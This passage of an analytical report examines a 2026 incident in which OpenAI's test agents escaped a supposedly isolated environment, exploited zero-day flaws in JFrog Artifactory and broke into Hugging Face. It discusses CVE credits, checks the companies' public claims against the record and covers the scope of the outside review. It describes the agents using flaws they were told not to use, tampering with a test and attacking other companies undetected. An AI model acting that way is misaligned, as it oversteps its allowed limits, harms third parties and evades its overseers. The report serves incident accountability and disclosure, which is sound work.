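Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, and for the agents' full records. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. OpenAI did give Hugging Face's staff access to its models for security work.

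On 31 July, Delangue called the attack a crime but said that Hugging Face did not want to sue. He said the company had about 200 employees and lacked the legal resources and the will for a court case, and he described its talks with OpenAI as "good conversations". No settlement or payment between the two companies has become public. Hugging Face can still sue until July 2028, because the CFAA gives victims two years to do so.

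## Who is credited with finding the flaw

The public records of the Artifactory flaws list several OpenAI employees as finders. The records do not mention OpenAI's models, which had exploited some of the flaws before the employees reported them.

### What credit is for

Public credit helps researchers find work and clients, because anyone can check that a vendor accepted their finding. Some vendors also pay a bounty, usually to the first person who reports a flaw.

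Labs also use credit as evidence of what their models can do. A real flaw in a well-known product is more convincing than a test score because the lab didn't design the problem and the vendor has confirmed the result. But a credit doesn't show how much the discovery cost. According to JFrog, the full chain of events behind the July attack took 3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would be $6 million.

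Other discoveries cost almost nothing. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested looking at file-management plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. Otto chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations, and followed the AI's directions without understanding many of the terms. The security company Patchstack received the report, and within 24 hours Otto had confirmation that the flaw was real. It was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-124251.

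Otto was unsure how to divide the credit, and wrote "I (We?)" when describing the choice of target. Calling Otto the finder is still reasonable, because Otto decided to look for a flaw, tested it and took responsibility for the report. In the July attack, by contrast, nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to look for flaws in Artifactory.

### The credit field

The standard format for CVE records, which the CVE Program publishes, has an optional field for credits. JFrog left it out of the record for CVE-2026-82329, the most serious of the flaws in the September attacks. Each credit contains a name, which can belong to a person, an organisation or a tool, and may also state a role. Four of the nine roles matter most here:

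- **Finder:** identifies the flaw.
- **Reporter:** notifies the vendor or the organisation that issues the CVE number.
- **Analyst:** checks that the flaw is real and how severe it is.
- **Tool:** helps someone discover or identify the flaw.

The remaining roles cover coordinators, sponsors and the people who write, review or test a fix.

CVE-2026-66384 shows how a vendor could record a model's discovery. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent running on its unreleased research model began exploiting this flaw, then a zero-day, to tamper with a test on OpenAI's own systems. JFrog published the record on 12 August. Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026), a copy of that record, credits only Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI, as the finder.

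JFrog could have added the model as a tool. That label suits cases like Otto's, in which a person uses a model to search for flaws, but here it would wrongly suggest that Kortchinsky directed the agent. The format also lets JFrog name the model as the finder and Kortchinsky as the analyst, which would be more accurate if Kortchinsky worked out the flaw from the agent's records. If Kortchinsky discovered it separately during OpenAI's later review, both were finders. Neither company has said which happened.

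### The names in the Artifactory records

JFrog wrote in July that OpenAI's models had "identified" the flaws, but also that it credits "the researchers behind each finding". Its CVE records name only the researchers. JFrog lists three OpenAI employees as finders: Matthew Bryant for CVE-2026-65921, Amy Burnett in the CVE Program's *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), and Khai Tran in the CVE Program's *JFrog Artifactory build environment properties exposure* (2026). An August record, Lutra Security's *Repository readers may access content outside configured upstream paths* (2026), also credits Tran.

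The records have a separate field for the source of the discovery. In the CVE Program's *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026), JFrog names Tran as the finder but gives the source as "UNKNOWN". The other July records above have the same combination. JFrog may have left the field at its default.

News reports described the credits differently. *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models*, an article on the technology site it-daily, said that three records named OpenAI researchers as reporters, but two of those records credit Tran as a finder. Paganini wrote that JFrog had credited OpenAI's models with nine flaws. JFrog's blog post praised the models, but its records credit people, one of whom does not work for OpenAI.

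Some of the OpenAI employees credited with finding flaws may well have found them during the later review that OpenAI (2026) mentioned in July. OpenAI has also used its models to search its important systems for weaknesses. Someone listed as a finder in these records could therefore have read the code, run a model on it or reconstructed what the agents had done.

The difference matters to customers and researchers as well as the finders. If a model discovered a flaw without being asked to look for it, customers have more reason to expect that another model will find it too. A researcher who used the credit field to count discoveries by AI would miss CVE-2026-66384, even though OpenAI has publicly said that its model exploited it as a zero-day.

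### The labs' rules

The standard credit line in OpenAI's disclosure policy is "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", which includes the name of OpenAI's AI agent for finding flaws. The policy also allows OpenAI to credit particular people, systems or agents, so the names in the Artifactory records are consistent with it, as a credit to the research model would have been. OpenAI generally does not take part in bounty programmes, which avoids the awkward situation of a vendor paying a lab for a flaw that the lab's model had used in an attack.

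Anthropic tells vendors when AI discovered a flaw, and it labels any draft patch so the maintainer knows whether a person or a model wrote it. But these labels are in private reports, and the maintainer may leave them out of the public record.

The fingerprints on Anthropic's dashboard can also help settle who found a flaw first if an outside researcher reports the same flaw before Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic computes each fingerprint from a file that includes the affected code, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the time of discovery (Anthropic, 2026). Changing even one letter of the file would change the fingerprint, so Anthropic cannot alter the details later without detection.

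The only evidence that Claude found the flaw unaided is Anthropic's description of the programme. The fingerprint does not prove it, because the file does not list the person involved or the version of the model.

In November 2025, Apple credited "Google Big Sleep", Google's AI agent, with finding several flaws in WebKit, the software that displays web pages in the Safari browser. Apple's notice makes the AI's role clear but doesn't show how much Google's staff contributed.

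The vendor often makes the final decision about credit, whatever the lab prefers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation whose remit best fits the product gets the first chance to issue a CVE number and publish the record. This is usually the vendor if it issues CVE numbers, as JFrog does.

Labs may soon write more of these records themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI labs could issue CVE numbers for flaws they find in other companies' products. A lab could not do this for a vendor that issues its own numbers, such as JFrog. For other vendors, it could publish a record if nobody else had done so within 72 hours. A person must check each finding, but the pilot has no rule on whether that person, the lab or the model should get the credit.

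### Whether a lab deserves credit after a break-in

Accuracy is a good reason to credit the lab. If JFrog had left OpenAI out, customers might have assumed that JFrog had found the flaws itself. Naming the finder is also part of the usual procedure, which CERT/CC recommends following even when the finder has misbehaved.

Credit might also encourage labs to report flaws. A lab that runs its own copy of a program can sometimes block a flaw without the vendor's help, as OpenAI did with the June flaw in Artifactory. A lab that expected only blame might fix its own copy without reporting the flaw.

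I doubt that credit in a CVE record would change such a decision. A company of OpenAI's size gains little from it, and legal duties or the fear of being found out probably matter more. Credit means more to the engineers who reconstruct the flaw from the model's records. That is a good reason to recognise their work, but not to present the break-in as the company's research.

Credit can also make a failure look like an achievement. JFrog's post drew an "optimistic" lesson from the incident and called AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". In a list of CVE credits, a flaw a lab noticed because its agents had taken over a server looks the same as one a researcher found through months of careful testing. A lab could count both in a total it shows to customers or investors.

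Independent researchers could reasonably object to the unequal treatment. A researcher who used a flaw to break into another company could lose any bounty and the legal protection the vendor offers, and might face criminal charges. OpenAI faces no known charges, and its employees received public credit.

The comparison is fairer to the company than to its employees. Nothing public suggests that the people named in the records told the agents to attack anyone, and they were free to examine OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory. Much of the difference also comes from criminal law, which usually depends on intent, and rules about credit can't change that. But vendors could treat labs and independent researchers alike by naming whoever found the flaw, disclosing any misuse, and paying no bounty for a flaw that the finder used in a break-in.

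Vendors could also give more credit to people who help fix flaws. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, panellist Stig Palmquist called for stronger incentives to fix flaws, not only to find and report them. The CVE format already has a credit role for people who test a fix. JFrog could have used it to credit OpenAI's staff for checking the patches, without suggesting that the break-in deserved a reward.

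### A record that also discloses the misuse

A vendor could credit the discovery and, in the same record, disclose that someone used the flaw without permission. The CVE format already has optional fields for exploitation and for a timeline. For CVE-2026-66384, the additions might look like this:

| Field | JFrog's record | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Kostya Kortchinsky, OpenAI (finder) | Unreleased OpenAI research model (finder); Kostya Kortchinsky, OpenAI (analyst, if that was Kortchinsky's role) |
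| Exploitation | None | An AI model under test used the flaw on OpenAI's own Artifactory without OpenAI's permission. No person directed it to do so. |
| Timeline | None | 9 July 2026: first known use. 12 August 2026: record published. |

The revision would help customers decide how urgently to search their own systems by telling them why CISA listed the flaw as exploited. CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws on 27 August, according to the tracking page *CVE-2026-66384* (2026). OpenAI had published its technical report the day before. CISA may have been responding to that report, or it may have had evidence of a separate attack. Customers cannot tell which from the present record, because the list's description of the flaw, which appears in stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), does not identify an attacker.

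The wording has to be specific to each flaw. It would be wrong to say the agents used CVE-2026-66384 to break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI says this part of their activity did not contribute to that attack. A single statement for a group of flaws would repeat the mistake in NCSC-NL's July notice. JFrog would need OpenAI to match each flaw with what the agents did. OpenAI has done this for CVE-2026-66384, but it describes the flaw from 26 June without a CVE number.

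Without the statement that no person directed the model, a reader who saw Kortchinsky's name beside a description of unauthorised use might think Kortchinsky was the attacker.

A lab's lawyers might object to the words "without permission", especially if the model had entered the systems of another company that could sue. The vendor could instead write that the model "went beyond the limits of a test", which gives customers the same warning without saying whether anyone broke the law. OpenAI has already published the facts about CVE-2026-66384, so the revised record would reveal little that could hurt OpenAI in court.

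JFrog could revise its records, because the format allows vendors to update them after publication. But it isn't obliged to, and a vendor may not want to draw attention to an attack on its product. CISA can add information to a record without the vendor's help, as it did when it marked CVE-2026-82329 as actively exploited. That label helps software sort flaws by urgency, but it doesn't distinguish a criminal attack from a lab's accident.

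The CVE Program's board could require vendors to disclose misuse, though its rules prevent it from applying the change to existing records. The pilot for AI labs would be a sensible place to start, because a lab taking part might have to write the public record of a flaw its own model had exploited. The lab would have an obvious reason to mention the discovery and leave out the attack.

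## What the companies say in public, checked against the record

A CVE record has a fixed format, but a company writing a blog post about an attack chooses what to mention. OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal all made public statements about the July attack. Few of their claims were plainly false, but several were true only in a narrower sense than most readers would have understood.

### How each company presented the attack

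OpenAI titled its announcement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It admitted in the opening paragraph, but not in the title, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It also called the attack unprecedented, included a chart of its models' growing hacking skills and invited security teams to apply for access to the models. OpenAI left out the alert of 27 June and the takeover of Artifactory that its staff had discovered on 5 July.

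OpenAI had reasons to seem both highly capable and in control. It sells these models, and Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted that the company was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful one. But defenders needed to know that AI agents could break into a company without a person directing them, and playing down what the models had done would have served them worse. OpenAI published the news just one day after finding out.

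Hugging Face began its notice of 16 July with its success in detecting the attack and analysing it with AI. The company also told users what to do and listed what it did not yet know. It did not say when the attacker first got in or how long it took anyone to react. One improvement it announced was that serious warnings would now reach a staff member within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the response may have been slower because the attack took place over a weekend.

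Hugging Face's business depends on openly available models, and it explained at length in its notice that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack while an open one had helped. This was useful advice for other victims, and Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a broader claim in a quotation for OpenAI's announcement, saying that AI safety would be solved "in the open". The quotation gave OpenAI a friendly statement from its victim and let Hugging Face promote openness to OpenAI's readers.

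JFrog made speed the main theme of its post, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*. That drew attention away from how many flaws Artifactory had. But JFrog did not say when OpenAI had reported each flaw or how long each fix had taken, so customers could not check how fast it had been.

Modal commented after Hugging Face mentioned an unnamed provider. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, reporting for Reuters, quoted Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who blamed a customer's unprotected application and said Modal's platform was unharmed. Cloud companies have to reassure customers that an intruder in one customer's application cannot reach the others. Bubna's published remarks do not cover when Modal learned of the intrusion or whether it had noticed that the agents were using its service as a base for several days.

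All four companies wrote calmly, and JFrog and Hugging Face thanked OpenAI. There is a good case for being polite, because a lab that expects public criticism may let its lawyers decide how little to tell the next vendor, and Hugging Face still needed OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues, who reviewed the agents' behaviour, acknowledge a similar worry about discouraging labs from inviting outside investigators. They say it affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

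JFrog could have thanked OpenAI for its report of 6 July and still mentioned that the agents had been using the flaw since 26 June.

### Eight claims compared with the evidence

| Claim | Made by | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI, 21 July | True under a narrow reading |
| The tests ran in a highly isolated environment | OpenAI, 21 July | True of the design, false in practice |
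| The models used one zero-day to reach the internet | OpenAI, 28 July | True under a narrow reading |
| No model planned for upcoming release helped exploit Hugging Face | OpenAI, 28 July | True under a narrow reading |
| OpenAI had found no other activity as serious | OpenAI, 28 July | Undecidable |
| OpenAI reported the flaws immediately | JFrog, 27 July | True of one flaw under a narrow reading; undecidable for the others |
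| OpenAI had a fully patched system within two days | JFrog, 5 August | False in the ordinary sense |
| Nobody broke into Modal's platform | Modal, 28 July | True on the public evidence |

**Who discovered the attack.** OpenAI's claim about "this anomalous activity" comes straight after a description of how its models got into Hugging Face's servers, so the phrase seems to mean that attack. In August, OpenAI dated the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its notice. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI says that attack was not part of the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

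The claim is therefore true only in that OpenAI's own monitoring showed its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to learn whom else they had attacked. The wording may have been careless rather than dishonest, because OpenAI's next sentence credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own machines. But the wording made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, and the announcement gave no date that would have corrected that impression.

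**The isolated environment.** OpenAI said the agents' network access was limited to installing software packages. It had designed the environment that way, but agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since May. The blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes the TechCrunch reporter Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, who attributed the attack to a human mistake in how OpenAI configured its systems.

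JFrog referred to several zero-days on 27 July, but OpenAI's update the next day mentioned one. Both statements can be true if the agents used a single flaw to get out before the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI still used the singular when describing that step.

OpenAI's explanation that its models had identified the other flaws "as part of our review" is more misleading than the number. It suggests that the models found them while helping OpenAI's investigators, but agents had already exploited at least three other flaws, on 26 June, 9 July and 13 July.

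**Models planned for release.** GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, but it was already on the market by 28 July, so it was no longer an upcoming model. The wording confused Forlini, who reported in Fortune that none of the models that had exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release.

The July update also did not mention that a model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release next, had taken part in the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed this in August, stressing that the model was distinct from Astra and had different later training. The July claim was still accurate because it concerned only Hugging Face, but anyone deciding whether Astra was safe to release would have wanted to know about the related model's role.

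**Other serious incidents.** OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no other incident as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement without details of them.

JFrog said that all the flaws were reported immediately. For the June flaw, that is fair only if the count starts on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff understood that agents had taken over Artifactory. Neither company has published the dates of the later reports. JFrog must have those dates and could settle the question by publishing them.

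**Fully patched within two days.** JFrog added this claim to its post after watching OpenAI's talk at Black Hat. JFrog wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but did not say which event it meant. None of the likely candidates makes the claim true:

- **The first use of a flaw, on 26 May, or the takeover of 26 June.** OpenAI had not reported any flaw to JFrog within two days of either.
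- **The outage of 4 July.** This is probably what JFrog meant, because OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory running early on 6 July. But OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable functions, and agents used another flaw to get out less than two days after the rebuild.
- **The alert of 19 July.** On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it was still working with the vendor on a patch.

One of the flaws that the agents exploited stayed open even longer. JFrog published CVE-2026-66384 on 12 August, a week after claiming that OpenAI's system had been fully patched. The versions it had recommended on 27 July did not fix the flaw. JFrog may have given OpenAI private patches earlier, but even then the claim is true only if "fully patched" means protected against the one flaw that OpenAI had reported by 6 July. JFrog called the two-day turnaround "the new bar", so it was asking other companies to match a result that it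 and OpenAI had not achieved.

**Modal's platform.** OpenAI's August report supports Modal's claim that the agents did not take control of its platform. They took control of a customer's container, a closed-off space for running one program. OpenAI relied partly on Modal's own assurance, so the report is not fully independent confirmation. There is no public evidence against Modal's claim.

It is less certain how exposed the customer's application was. Bubna said that anyone on the internet could run code there. OpenAI agrees that the application did not require authentication, but also reports in its timeline that agents shared an access key for it. Willison, who summarised the Black Hat talk, mentions a weak key. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the customer's mistake was using a weak key or using none.

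News reports blurred the distinction between Modal and its customer. Axios called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, although its article also quoted Bubna's explanation. Fortune (2026) more accurately called Modal the second company affected. Hugging Face could have prevented some of this confusion. In the summary that Schneier quotes, it said that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. It clarified Modal's role only in a later edit to the timeline, which Forlini noted it had made "quietly". A dated correction would have alerted people who had read the original.

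### Was the announcement an advertisement?

Several critics thought OpenAI had turned an accident into publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called its disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the cloud storage company Box, thought both companies came out looking too good, with OpenAI showing off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible.

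Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to saying that the AI had "gone rogue", because the phrase makes the accident sound like the model's fault instead of the result of a badly run experiment. Modal used the word "rogue" in its statement, but OpenAI did not in its July announcement. Klingebiel's criticism still partly applies to OpenAI, which described in detail what the models did but said very little about its staff's decisions, such as letting the tests continue on 27 June.

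Some people went further and suggested that the attack itself was a marketing stunt. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, attacked a partner and failed to notice for days. The blogger thezvi reports in *What Happened* that OpenAI delayed Astra and took other burdensome precautions, which also makes a stunt implausible. In the same post, thezvi argues that the company still did not understand how badly it had failed. Hutchins made a different accusation, that OpenAI exploited a real accident, and none of these points rebut it.

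The critics also disagreed with OpenAI about how much skill the attack required. OpenAI said the attack involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar in most networks if someone had built the right tools around it. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's test environment was more secure. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers considered the attack noisy, its techniques old and the break-in preventable.

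Ptacek was writing the day after OpenAI's announcement, before most of the technical details were public, and offered an opinion rather than a test. The agents later turned out to have exploited several previously unknown flaws, which is good evidence of skill. They also had a lot of computing power and used passwords that people had left in public. Hugging Face thought that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed mainly in how quickly they could try one path after another.

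The attack therefore shows what hundreds of poorly supervised agents can do with a large budget, but it is weaker evidence of what one agent could do against a company that was watching closely. OpenAI's lack of supervision was as important as its models' abilities, but the July announcement mentioned monitoring only as something to improve.

### What OpenAI left out, and how it replied

In Fortune on 29 July, Forlini compared Hugging Face's 23-page timeline with OpenAI's seven-bullet update and pointed out that OpenAI had still not said when it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI, which had promised a fuller report in the coming weeks, gave that date at Black Hat a week later and published the report on 26 August.

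Forlini also asked whether more than two models had been involved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had mentioned two but had described "a combination of different models", which left the possibility open. In August, OpenAI said there were two. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the experimental model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent, but they cannot rule out a small contribution from another model.

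The August report contained no code and none of the messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. It also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about them, according to Forlini. In the outside review, Wijk and colleagues did not publish the instructions in full, but they report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. This makes it harder to argue that the agents were only doing what they were told.

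Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter than OpenAI's report about the early signals, stating that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier, which is also accurate, but only Axios made clear that someone had made a mistake.

### What the outside review was asked to cover

OpenAI agreed the terms of the review with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July. They were to answer seven questions about the attack:

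1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions, none of which concerns how it handled the disclosure. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned improvements and the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first escapes in May and the days when it discovered its role and told Hugging Face and the public.

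OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after receiving its comments. The reviewers report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

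Wijk and colleagues were open about all of this, which makes their findings easier to trust. But readers could mistake the review for support of OpenAI's whole account. CrowdStrike's work may not cover when OpenAI's staff reported the models' actions either. In July, OpenAI described CrowdStrike's job as checking what the models had done and whom they had affected.

METR has called for more thorough investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour and test which parts of the training caused it. That would help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Judging OpenAI's disclosures would require other evidence, such as the staff's messages about the June alert and the company's emails to JFrog.

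### A checklist for the first statement

A company's first statement deserves particular care because it shapes much of the later coverage. Straight Arrow found that national news organisations had mostly repeated the framing of OpenAI's announcement.

A truthful first statement should cover five points. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July covered four of them but gave no date for the next update. OpenAI promised more details when its investigation was complete, but didn't say when that would be. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI could have written on 21 July, using only facts it had by then and without naming Artifactory before a fix was ready.

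| Point | Possible wording for 21 July |
|---|---|
| What we know | Our AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 5 July we had found that agents had taken over software in our test environment. We resumed testing on 7 July. |
| What we don't know | We don't yet know everything the agents copied or how many other organisations they reached. |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. We did not notice it. On 19 July our monitoring detected agents attacking our own systems, and Hugging Face helped us make the connection the next day. |
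| Who has been told | We reported a first flaw to the software's vendor on 6 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July that our agents were probably responsible. We will contact anyone else affected as soon as we identify them. |
| When the next update comes | We will publish an update on 28 July, even if we have nothing new to report. |
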